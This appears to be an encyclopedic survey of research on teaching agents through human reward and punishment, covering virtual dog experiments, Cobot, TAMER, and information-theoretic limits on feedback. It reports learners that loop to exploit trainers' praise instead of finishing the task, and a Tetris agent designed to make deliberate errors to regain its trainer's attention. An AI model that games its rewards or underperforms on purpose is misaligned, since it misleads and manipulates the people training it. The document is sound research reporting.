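# Teaching agents by reward and punishment: how fast non-experts can do it, and what speeds it up

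## What is teaching by reward and punishment?

Teaching by reward and punishment is a way for a person to train a computer program or a robot without programming it. The person watches the machine act and signals "good" or "bad", and the machine adjusts its behaviour in response. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, but the score that drives the learning comes from a person instead of the task. Researchers want the method to work for people with no technical training, and much of their work is on how quickly such people can get results.

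### A session with a virtual dog

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, ran sessions of this kind with 60 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker trained a virtual dog on a grid of coloured rooms, some with a chair or a bag in them. Every exercise came with a command, such as "move to the yellow room" or "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog moved one square every half-second to two seconds, depending on the version of the experiment, and pushed objects by walking into them. The worker could press a green button to reward the dog or a red one to punish it (the colours come from Brown CS's *GeekWire Reviews James MacGlashan And Michael Littman's Work With Training Virtual Agents* (2016)). Workers could not steer the dog, reword the command or explain what had gone wrong.

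Suppose the command is to go to the yellow room and the dog heads for the blue one. The worker presses red to punish it. A tutorial has explained that a punishment can mean "consider a different task from the one you are carrying out". If the dog then turns towards the yellow room, the worker presses green to reward it, perhaps several times, but may give no reward once the dog seems to have understood. The worker also decides when to stop teaching. The researchers excluded the 11.3% of participants who failed a short test after the tutorial.

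### The terms, with the dog as example

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) set out the standard vocabulary in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The dog is the *agent* and the worker is the *trainer*. A *state*, s, is the situation in which the agent has to act, which here means the positions of the dog and the objects. An *action*, a, is a move the agent can make. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A policy can always choose the same action in a given state, such as going east, or it can choose at random.

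In a simplified description, the trainer has one *target policy*, π*, in mind, and the agent's job is to reach it. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, noted that trainers mostly accept any policy from a set that they consider good enough. They based this on watching people, not on an experiment. The set can grow when trainers get bored and shrink when the agent does better than they expected.

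In ordinary reinforcement learning, the task itself provides a score, such as points in a game, called the *environment reward* R. The dog gets no environment reward, and only the trainer decides what counts as good behaviour. The remaining terms are easier to explain with an environment reward, though, so we will assume for now that the dog gets one point for reaching the yellow room.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a future reward counts relative to an immediate one. A reward on the next step counts in full, a reward one step later is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1.

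Now put the dog at a fork, with γ = 0.9. East leads to the yellow room in two steps; north gets there by another corridor in four. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the dog walks straight on once it has chosen a corridor, Q is 0.9 for east and 0.9³, or 0.729, for north. The *state value* V(s) is what the agent can expect from the state as a whole, which is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. For a dog that goes east half the time and north half the time, V(s) is about 0.815. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

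A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Going east has an advantage of about +0.086, and going north has an advantage of about −0.086. These numbers depend on the dog's current habits as well as on the corridors. Once the dog always goes east, V(s) rises to 0.9 and the advantage of going east drops to zero, although the step is as good as before.

With a human trainer, the agent has no reward function R to work from, only scattered button presses. Many systems therefore learn a *reward model*, a function that predicts how the trainer would judge a given action in a given state. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) write H(s, a) for the trainer's real pattern of judgement and Ĥ(s, a) for the learned estimate.

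A person's signal also arrives late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted it, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. A dog that steps every half-second may have taken another step by then, so the red press for a wrong turn gets applied to the later step. Working out which past actions a delayed signal refers to is called *credit assignment*. It can be much harder with environment rewards. For example, a draughts program that gets a score only at the end of the game has to spread that result over every move it made. A person who has already thought about where a bad move leads can frown at the move itself. Knox and colleagues conjectured that this largely removes the long-range problem and leaves only the short delay of human reaction time to account for.

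### Judging, as opposed to showing or telling

*Evaluative feedback* is a signal that rates what an agent has done as good, bad or a number in between, without indicating what to do instead. If a trainer punishes an agent for stepping east, the agent still doesn't know whether to go north, south or west. The computer scientist Andrew Barto points out that a learner that gets only evaluations has to actively try alternatives, compare the results and shift towards the better ones.

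People can also teach machines in other ways, most of which give the machine more information. In a demonstration, the person performs the task or steers the agent through it, and the agent copies. In a correction, the person replaces one action with a better one, for example by pushing a robot's arm back on course. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour without scoring either. In an instruction, the person says what to do, either once or as a rule for a kind of situation. Every exercise in the dog experiment also began with an instruction, but the researchers had fixed the wording, so the workers could only evaluate the behaviour.

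People use reward and punishment, the poorest of these signals, because they require so little of the trainer. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) notes that the trainer only has to observe the behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal. Many tasks are too hard for most people to demonstrate. A robot may have more joints than anyone could control from a handset, and few people can fly a helicopter even in simulation, though many can see that it is wobbling. Trainers also sometimes know that a performance was bad without knowing why, so they can judge it but not give advice.

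Knox and Stone also objected that most systems needed advice to be written in a scripting or programming language. That objection is weaker now that agents take instructions in ordinary English. Their argument that evaluating a performance takes less thought than giving one has held up better, though they call it an intuitive assertion and did not measure it.

Evaluative feedback also means that nobody has to write a reward function. Writing one is hard when a task has several aims at once (a car should stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast), and hopeless when the right behaviour depends on who owns the machine. The last reason for using feedback was that agents that learn from scratch often need hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of attempts. Faster computers do not help a physical robot, which has to carry out every attempt in the real world. Knox and colleagues give the example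 of a robotic car, which cannot take a thousand attempts to learn to drive on mountain roads. If a person could point out mistakes early, the robot might need far fewer attempts.

### From animal training to Cobot

The field took its model and some of its vocabulary from animal trainers. *Shaping* means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. To teach an animal to enter a crate, for example, a trainer first gives it a treat for facing the crate, then only for walking up to it, and finally only for going in. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the word to B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", and mentions zookeepers who have used the technique to get blood samples from grizzly bears. In clicker training, a common form of shaping, the trainer first pairs a clicking sound with food and then uses the click as the reward.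 Around 2002, one research group tried clicker training on a robotic dog and another tried it on a simulated dog, though Knox and Stone note that neither group measured performance against an explicit standard.

MacGlashan and colleagues cite animal training as proof that teaching by reward and punishment can work. With simple positive and negative signals, people have taught animals to guide the blind, find mines in the ocean and detect cancer. This is good evidence that people can teach this way, but much weaker evidence that programs can learn this way, because a dog starts with a great deal that a program lacks. The same researchers concede that traditional learning algorithms had largely failed to benefit from the strategies expert animal trainers use.

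The first of these agents that a large public could use was Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *Cobot*). LambdaMOO was a text-based online world, founded in 1990, where people talked in virtual rooms and typed verbs to act out what their characters were doing. Cobot spent most of its time in the busy Living Room, where every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: staying silent, raising a topic (in four versions), starting a word game known as a roll call (in two), commenting on the mood of the room, or introducing two users to each other. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. These signals were easy to add because users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from either (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2000).

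Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 gave 20 signals or fewer and one, "User M", gave 594. Cobot learned a clear policy for User M, choosing roll calls with probability 0.99. For most other users, its policy stayed close to random.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would mean failure in a normal reinforcement-learning experiment. Isbell and colleagues argue that here it fell partly because satisfied people stop giving feedback. Their two most dedicated trainers gave less reward and less punishment even though Cobot had adapted to their tastes. Tastes also drifted, so a joke that was fun in May could be irritating by September. The satisfaction explanation rests mainly on those two users, and nobody can repeat the same chat-room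 interactions to check it. Still, it is a problem for treating a person's approval as just another score to maximize.

Cobot had fed its rewards into a standard learning algorithm. Knox and Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, thought learning from human signals deserved its own problem statement, which they called the Shaping Problem. An agent receives a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action in each. A human trainer, who understands some measure of performance fixed in advance, watches and occasionally gives positive and negative signals h₁, h₂, …, which correlate with the trainer's assessment of the agent's recent actions. The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, by that measure, from this input alone.

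UT Austin's *The Interactive Shaping Problem* explains that the broad goal is to teach agents any task at all, but that a fixed measure makes it possible to evaluate how well an algorithm did. Experiments that use such a measure test people on tasks with a known right answer, whereas the owner of a household robot may want something that no measure captures. Knox and Stone's solution was TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's judgement and takes the action it predicts the trainer will like best.

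### What a press means, and how much it carries

The word "correlate" in that problem statement leaves open what a button press means. When the worker presses green, she may mean that this step was right, that it was better than the dog's last attempt, or that the dog seems to have understood the command at last, or she may only be encouraging it. Each reading calls for a different change in the agent. If presses are points to collect, the agent should go back and repeat whatever earned one, but if they are comments on its policy, it should carry on to the yellow room. Silence is also ambiguous, as Cobot's makers found, because a trainer who says nothing may be content, distracted or gone.

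A reward or punishment carries very little information, even when its meaning is clear. Alan Turing (1950) made this point when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it partly by rewards and punishments. If the teacher has no other way of communicating, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. He imagined a child who would be "very sore indeed" after having to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess.

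A signal with two possible values can at best halve the number of possible policies, so n signals can single out one policy among 2ⁿ. For a dog on a grid of 100 squares, with four moves available in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or 2²⁰⁰. Even a trainer who never made a mistake would need at least 200 signals if what the dog learned about one square didn't help it with the others. At two seconds a step, with a signal after every step, that would take almost seven minutes. If the trainer responded to only one step in twenty, as Cobot's users did, it would take more than two hours.

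The dog in the experiment had a big advantage, because it began with a list of possible tasks and could plan a route for each. With five room colours and two kinds of object in five colours each, there are only 55 possible commands of the sort Peng and colleagues used, and six perfect presses would be enough to tell them apart. Six is the minimum, because real presses come late, are sometimes wrong and often don't come at all. Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give orders in some language and so use far fewer rewards and punishments.

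## What do people mean by a reward or a punishment?

When a trainer gives a dog a biscuit, she may be giving it an incentive or telling it something. Psychologists have usually assumed that she is giving it an incentive. The biscuit then works like any other pleasant result of the dog's behaviour, and the trainer has to arrange biscuits and scoldings so that the dog does best by doing what she wants. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), call this hypothesis feedback as *reinforcement* and compare it with another, feedback as *communication*. If feedback is communication, the biscuit is a sign that the last step was right, and the trainer relies on the dog to work out what she wants.

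For a task as simple as pressing one lever, the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour from everyone, but their predictions differ when an action can take the learner back to a place where it has already earned a reward.

### Two kinds of learner

Ho and colleagues defined two learners, one for each hypothesis, rather than modeling the trainers, and asked which learner people's feedback would successfully teach. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the fuller version. Feedback at step t is a number fₜ between −1 (the worst punishment) and +1 (the best reward).

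The *reward-maximizer* treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It values an action by the feedback it gets now plus the most it can expect to collect afterwards, with the discount factor γ applied as usual:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over π of E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

A reward-maximizer takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Most standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are reward-maximizers in this sense, however they estimate those values.

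The other learner, which Ho and colleagues call *action-signalling* and which we can call a *sign-reader*, treats feedback as evidence about the target policy π*. It starts with a probability for every policy the trainer might have in mind and updates these after each signal by Bayes' rule. After a history h of states, actions and feedback,

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

In each state, it then adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend each action and takes the action with the highest total. The method also requires the probability of a given signal f when the action was right and when it was wrong. Ho and colleagues used 1/(1 + e^(−βf)) for a right action and 1/(1 + e^(βf)) for a wrong one, with β = 2. The ratio of the two is e^(βf), so a full reward multiplies the odds that the action was right by e², about 7.4. A half-strength punishment divides the odds by about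 2.7, and silence leaves them unchanged.

### A loop that pays

Suppose a corridor has two squares, A and B, with a goal beyond B. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for the step back from B to A. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. This seems like a sensible way to teach.

Now put a reward-maximizer at B. Stepping into the goal is worth 1, and then there is nothing more to collect. Stepping back costs 0.5, but the next step forward earns 1 again, so going back and forth forever is worth

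−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.82. The loop is worth 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and almost 25 at γ = 0.99. The agent has learned to do exactly what the trainer rewarded and will never reach the goal.

The sign-reader, by contrast, reaches the goal. Suppose it has tried each action at B once. The +1 for going forward and the −0.5 for going back together put the odds that forward is the right action at e³, or about 20 to 1, so it goes forward.

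Such a loop is a *positive reward cycle*. The idea comes from work on extra rewards that programmers add to speed up learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it rode in a loop to collect the reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, each situation has a "potential", like a height on a hill, and the extra reward for a move is the discounted potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one. The agent then loses by coming down whatever it gained by going up.

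For their theorem, Ho and colleagues define the cycle more strictly, as a loop that departs from the target policy and brings the learner more reward than following it. If a trainer's feedback contains such a cycle and never changes, she cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximizing learner, because the learner will settle on a different behavior that brings more reward.

At γ = 0.9, the trainer in the corridor could fix the problem by punishing the backward step by at least 0.71, cutting the reward for reaching B to 0.77 or less, or raising the reward for the goal above 2.1. But to see that any of this was necessary, she would have to think about the sum of future rewards. In a larger task, every reward for an intermediate step also raises the value of the steps that lead back to it, and each of those needs its own correction. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017)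 gives this as a reason to expect that people would rather communicate than manage incentives. Expert animal trainers do manage incentives. At each stage of shaping, they stop rewarding the behavior from the previous stage, so the animal can't keep collecting rewards for it.

### How people pay virtual dogs

The 2015 experiments used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and the house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden, where the dog must not go.

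In the first experiment, 39 people each helped train a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog took one step, and together the 24 steps covered every possible move on the map. After each step the person set a slider, which ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. This gave the researchers each trainer's value for every move. They then added up these values along a six-step loop that went up twice and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. Four of those moves are good (three along the path and one out of the garden) and two are bad.

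For 36 of the 39 people, the loop gave the dog a net reward, on average +1.20, or slightly more than one serving of treats. A trainer could see no problem with this if she thought that dogs cannot weigh a scolding now against praise later. So the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, and 35 of the 39 thought it would.

A reward-maximizer won't necessarily go round a loop just because the loop gives a positive net reward. In the corridor at γ = 0.7, the loop is worth 0.39, which is less than the 1 for finishing. In 2019, Ho and colleagues therefore computed the best policy for a reward-maximizer under each person's set of rewards and punishments. At γ = 0.99, the best policy looped for 38 of the 39 sets, and the finding held at several other values of γ.

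A further experiment tested whether the slider's wording had produced the result, since praise and scolding are speech, while shocks and biscuits are classic tools of reinforcement. Another 80 people did the same task, half with a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half with a purely verbal one. Loops appeared for 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the verbal one. People apparently use physical rewards and punishments in much the same way as verbal ones.

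The average obscures two quite different ways of giving feedback. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants' sets of rewards and punishments by similarity, they found two large clusters of 17 people each and a mixed remainder of 5. (A 2019 reanalysis with a different distance measure gave 15, 16 and 8.) People in one large cluster rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Those in the other rewarded the dog for being on the path and punished it for being in the garden, whichever way it was heading, which the researchers call *state training*. Only one person, in the mixed group, gave the rewards and punishments that a reward-maximizer would need.

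State training causes problems under both hypotheses. In the corridor it would mean giving +1 for the step back as well, and looping would then earn more than finishing for any γ above zero. The simple sign-reader would do little better, because it would have equal evidence for both actions at B and have to guess. Most of these trainers had understood the task, since 12 of the 17 mentioned going to the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. Perhaps they meant to teach "stay on the path" first and "go to the house" later, or assumed that the dog could already tell a path from a flower bed and only needed to learn which was allowed. It is impossible to tell from this experiment, because each dog took just one step.

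### Does the praise stop?

A trainer who meets each dog only once has no chance to withdraw a reward, so in the second experiment 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days" of up to six steps each. The researchers had scripted the dog to improve whatever people did. It walked perfectly on days six and seven, and on day eight it went round the loop. Nobody rated it as completely unresponsive to their teaching.

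The loop still yielded a net positive reward for 24 of the 37, with an average of +0.67. This majority was much smaller than before because people's rewards for correct steps shrank from day to day, though they stayed positive.

Confusion about how well the dog was doing does not explain the loops. People rated its ability after each day, and their ratings correlated strongly with its probability of choosing the best move (average r = 0.93). They were probably worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before. Ho and colleagues first reported a correlation of 0.85 for these judgments, but their 2019 analysis of the same experiment put it at 0.44.

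The loop may stop yielding a net reward if training lasts longer. Ho and colleagues ran a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it went round the loop. The average net reward for the loop was then +0.19, which they could not distinguish from zero, though correct steps along the path still earned about 0.43 each. They point out that other loops may still have yielded a net reward, and that anyone deliberately removing an incentive could have done it much faster. That seems right, but the result does weaken the case against reinforcement, since these trainers had drifted towards rewards under which a reward-maximizer could behave correctly. However, this dog behaved perfectly for seven days only because it was following a script. A real reward-maximizer would have found the loop earlier, while the praise was still generous.

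Declining praise fits neither simple model. If each reward only marks a step as right, the hundredth correct step should get the same mark as the first. Trainers may have nothing left to tell the dog, they may be weaning it off treats, or their feedback may depend on the learner's progress. Whatever the reason, an agent that collects rewards gradually unlearns the behaviour that earned them once they stop, as Ho and colleagues note in their 2017 paper. Psychologists call this *extinction*. A sign-reader keeps what it has learned, because it does not count missing feedback as evidence either way.

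### Teaching a learner that exploits the rewards

The scripted dog never exploited people's praise. People might well train differently once they saw a dog going back and forth to collect praise, and the 2019 paper tested this with real learning algorithms. In each of its three experiments, 180 people each trained one of six algorithms for ten days of at most ten steps.

Two of the six were sign-readers and four were reward-maximizers. Of the reward-maximizers, two learned the value of each move by trial and error (*model-free* learning), and two planned using a map of the garden (*model-based* learning). One of each pair was optimistic, meaning that it initially assumed high rewards wherever it had not yet been. In the first experiment, the dogs took a random step one time in five. In the second, they always took the step they currently rated best. The third experiment replaced the dog with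 a four-year-old called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom on the wooden floor without treading mud into a white carpet.

Before the first experiment, Ho and colleagues checked in simulation that all six pupils could learn the task in the time available. All six learned it when the trainer rewarded only the final step into the house and punished every step into the garden or back along the path. This simple incentive scheme worked even on the sign-readers. People could therefore have used it to teach any of the pupils, and they had a reason to, because the researchers had promised a bonus for a dog that later did well on its own.

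In all three experiments, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the learners that read feedback as a sign of whether an action was right reliably went on to the house. The reward-maximizers stayed on the path and collected praise. The planners were harder to teach than the trial-and-error learners. The researchers attribute this to the planners being better at maximizing reward, because an algorithm with a map finds a rewarding loop sooner.

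The trainers did not adapt either. In the first experiment, they praised intermediate steps as much when teaching reward-maximizers as when teaching sign-readers. If anything, they erred in the wrong direction, giving the planners slightly more than the trial-and-error learners (about 0.05 on the scale from −1 to +1). In the second experiment, they gave reward-maximizers a little extra for the later steps on the path, and in the third the researchers found no difference. A hundred steps is not long, and some trainers might have adapted eventually. But a trainer who needs longer than that to notice a loop in a nine-tile garden is unlikely to set a household robot's rewards well.

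### Communication, or a short-sighted pupil?

These experiments are strong evidence that people do not design rewards for a learner that looks far ahead. The 2019 paper's title makes a stronger claim, that people teach by communication. But a reward-maximizer with γ = 0 ignores the future and chooses whatever got the best response last time. It would walk straight to the goal in the corridor, like a sign-reader. So trainers may be sending messages, or they may be rewarding a learner that they take to be short-sighted. The question about two scoldings and four praises helps only a little to settle this, because someone can believe that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises without believing that it would plan six moves ahead to get them.

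Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, compared the possibilities directly. The group, two of whom also co-wrote the 2019 paper, recruited 791 people to train dogs in a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to walk right from every tile, but it started on the tile next to the door, so the trainer had to lure it away first and then turn it round, within 40 steps. The reward-maximizers in this study had a learning rate of 0.9, so each new signal almost overwrote the old estimate.

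| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward-maximizer, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Reward-maximizer, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Reward-maximizer, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Reward-maximizer, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Sign-reader that adds up feedback | 30–33% |
| Sign-reader that averages feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the display, one of which let trainers preview how each possible signal would change the dog's "brain". The preview saved a step or two but did not significantly raise the success rate. The researchers also discarded 9% of the dogs for learning implausibly fast, so the raw success rates were somewhat higher.

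The reward-maximizers became easier to teach as γ fell, which agrees with the earlier work. The sign-readers did surprisingly badly. Chuang and colleagues show that a simple sign-reader keeps a running total of the feedback for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest total, which makes it a kind of reward-maximizer that ignores the future and has a long memory. The long memory probably hurt it here, since the task required trainers to teach one thing and then its opposite. On this evidence, people find it easiest to teach a program that ignores the future and responds at once to the latest signal. This doesn't show whether they think of that signal as a message, but a program may be able to learn from them either way.

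Some evidence that people intend feedback as a message comes from outside these garden experiments. Ho and colleagues cite studies of revenge in which people who had punished a wrongdoer were satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed that he understood why. They also concede that the two hypotheses are not mutually exclusive. If feedback were only a code, a shock could mean "right" as easily as "wrong", but nobody would use it that way.

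Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, independently found the same problem, which they called "positive circuits", and attributed it to a bias towards giving positive reward. Such a bias would make loops more likely, but it can't fully explain them. In the first garden experiment, feedback averaged −0.03 over all moves, almost exactly balanced, and the loops came from which moves people rewarded.

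They also came from the way the task ends. In the corridor, the goal is unattractive partly because reaching it stops the rewards. Suppose instead that the dog goes straight back to A after reaching the goal, and training continues. From B, finishing and stepping back now both lead to A, so the future is the same either way and only the immediate +1 or −0.5 matters. The dog finishes at any value of γ. Knox and Stone (2014) made this kind of change to simple tasks and found that it reduced the trouble and in some cases removed it. In several user studies, people then trained what the researchers describe as the first algorithm to learn from human reward while taking the future into account. So people can teach a reward-maximizer if the designer sets up the task so that the way they naturally give rewards does no harm.

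It is less clear how much of this applies to real dogs and children. Both are good at collecting rewards, and people do manage to teach them. Ho and colleagues suggest that dogs and children read feedback as communication, but they did not test any, and they leave open whether real children exploit loops in their parents' praise. A real dog also has its own reasons to go indoors. At γ = 0.9, a dinner behind the door worth 1.2 on the trainer's scale would be enough to break the loop in the corridor. The virtual dogs had no such extra reward, and neither does any other agent whose only reward is its trainer's feedback.

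## Why is learning from a person's feedback slow?

Even an agent that interprets every press correctly can't learn faster than the presses supply information. Four things set the pace: how many signals the trainer gives per minute, how much information each signal carries, how much information it takes to single out the behaviour the trainer wants, and how much of the incoming information the agent puts to use. Roughly,

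minutes of teaching = bits required ÷ (signals per minute × bits per signal × share of the bits used)

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An agent can use more of the information in a person's button presses by applying feedback about one situation to similar ones, or by learning from each press more than once.

Learning is slow partly because human trainers take time to react, make mistakes and run out of patience. Its speed also depends on the designer, who decides how fast the agent moves, when to ask the trainer for a judgement, what knowledge the agent has before teaching starts and how it uses each button press.

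### An hour or two minutes

Turing's limit of one bit per reward or punishment holds for a teacher who makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the trainer presses the wrong button one time in five, at random. (The figure is an assumption, not a measurement.) Information theory gives the most that a two-valued signal can carry when it is wrong with probability e:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

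When one press in five is wrong (e = 0.2), each press carries 0.28 bits. Almost three-quarters of the information is lost because the agent can't tell which presses are wrong. With a press every five seconds, the trainer supplies about 3.3 bits a minute.

How long the teaching takes depends on what the agent knows at the start. An agent that stores the move for each square of a 100-square grid separately in a lookup table needs 200 bits, which take an hour at this rate. If the agent can already carry out 100 tasks and only has to learn which one the person wants, it needs log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which take two minutes.

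| Trainer | Lookup table for 100 squares | List of 100 known tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One press every 5 seconds, 20% wrong | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One press every 5 seconds, none wrong | 17 minutes | 33 seconds |
| One press a second, 20% wrong | 12 minutes | 24 seconds |
| One press a second, none wrong | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 7 seconds |

These are lower bounds. They assume that the agent learns all it can from each verdict and always takes the step whose verdict will be most informative, so real teaching takes longer. Still, a flawless trainer pressing once a second would need longer to fill the lookup table than a fallible one pressing every five seconds would need to pick a task from the list. Prior knowledge therefore helps more than faster pressing, but the list has to contain the task the trainer wants, because pressing can only select among the tasks on it.

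### How often people press

Feedback comes late because a trainer has to see a step before judging it. Knox and Stone assumed that no press arrives within 0.2 seconds of the event it refers to. They based this on a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who timed people as they searched for an item on a display or in memory, and they reproduce his response times on a scale from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. A longer search on the display delayed even the fastest answers, while a longer search in memory mostly added more very slow ones. The second pattern is worse for an agent, which could correct for a constant delay but not for one that varies from press to press.

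Reaction time therefore limits a trainer to about one considered press a second. Knox and Stone concluded from experience that several seconds between steps are enough for people to judge each step, and that several steps a second are too many. Their Tetris agent placed less than one piece a second, which was slow enough. In their other test, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent chose an action every 150 milliseconds, so a press that came 0.6 seconds late arrived four actions after the one it was about, and the agent had to spread the credit over several recent actions. A designer can slow down a simulated car, but a real helicopter has to keep acting while its trainer reacts.

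Most people give feedback much less often than their reaction times would allow. Cobot's users responded to one action in twenty. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which human teachers, whose only job was to teach, still gave no feedback 30% of the time on average.

The rate drops further when people have other work to do. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people sorted crates by colour in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates. As a side task, they answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. The 21 people who got a prompt after every third delivery gave 9.2 ratings on average, and the 23 who had to open the form themselves gave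 5.2. The researchers excluded four more people who never gave a rating. At 0.28 bits each, 9.2 ratings provide 2.6 bits, so even picking one task from a list of 100 would take more than two and a half such sessions.

The interface can help people give feedback faster. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), mostly expert users compared pieces of behaviour for 21 minutes with each of two tools. On average, they gave 86.7% more preferences with an interactive tool for comparing whole groups than with one that showed two pieces at a time. The interactive tool also led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions.

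### Fatigue, and two experiments with Tetris

Peng and colleagues designed their virtual dog on the premise that trainers give less feedback as they tire. Trainers also stop when they don't think they can train the agent to do any better. In Knox and Stone's Tetris study, most had stopped giving feedback for this reason by the end of the fifth game.

The most detailed study of how often people give feedback, and why, is *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012). Undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin trained a Tetris agent with two keys, one for positive and one for negative feedback. The agent chose where to put each piece, and the trainer could judge that choice while the next piece was falling. Pressing a key repeatedly made the signal stronger, up to +4 or −4. To measure what the agent had learned, the researchers froze it after every block of 80 placements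 and counted the lines it cleared in 20 games without a trainer.

Their first experiment tested whether it matters if people believe that the agent is learning. Of the 57 participants, 27 knew they were teaching, and 30 thought they were critiquing a recording. The researchers suspected that teachers might give less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, in which case designers would get more feedback by deceiving them, or that teachers might be more engaged than critics and do better. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures, so the lack of a significant difference was probably not just due to having too few participants.

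Peng and colleagues cite a study by Knox and colleagues as evidence that people can give less feedback as training goes on. Knox and colleagues plotted the feedback rate for each block of training, but their statistical tests compared groups of trainers, not early blocks with late ones. The study therefore gives no estimate of the decline's size, and it can't show whether trainers gave less feedback because they were tired or because they were satisfied with the agent's improvement.

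The second experiment tested whether an agent can win back a trainer's attention by playing badly on purpose. There were three groups:

- In the *greedy* group (19 people), the agent always made the placement it predicted the trainer would like best.
- In the *reactive* group (30 people), the agent made worse placements when its trainer's recent feedback became sparse. It chose at random among five options, from the best to the worst by its own estimate, and the odds shifted towards the bad ones as feedback dropped.
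- In the *yoked* group (30 people), the agent also made bad placements, but it followed the feedback record of a trainer in the reactive group. Its lapses had nothing to do with what its own trainer was doing.

Across all trainers, deliberate errors did not significantly change how often people gave feedback, but they made the agents worse. In the test games, where every agent played its best, the greedy group cleared significantly more lines than the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024).

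Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines, reasoning that nobody notices a deliberate mistake by an agent that plays badly. This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave feedback more often than the greedy group from the third block on, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The researchers call this the first causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention. That is too strong, because deliberate errors affected how well the agents learned. Choosing trainers by their agents' performance therefore removed different kinds of people from each group, and random assignment no longer guaranteed a fair comparison.

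A change in the instructions had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, the instructions were to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second, they were to press it if you felt it was *necessary* to reward or punish. The greedy group in the second experiment gave feedback less often than the almost identical teaching group in the first, as the researchers had intended. People were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, but the difference suggests that what looks like patience in giving feedback depends partly on how the request is worded.

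### How much a press carries

The more predictable feedback is, the less information it carries. If 93% of a trainer's ratings are positive, each rating carries at most 0.37 bits on average, even if the trainer never makes a mistake. People gave more positive than negative reward in both Tetris experiments, consistent with earlier findings by the roboticists Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal.

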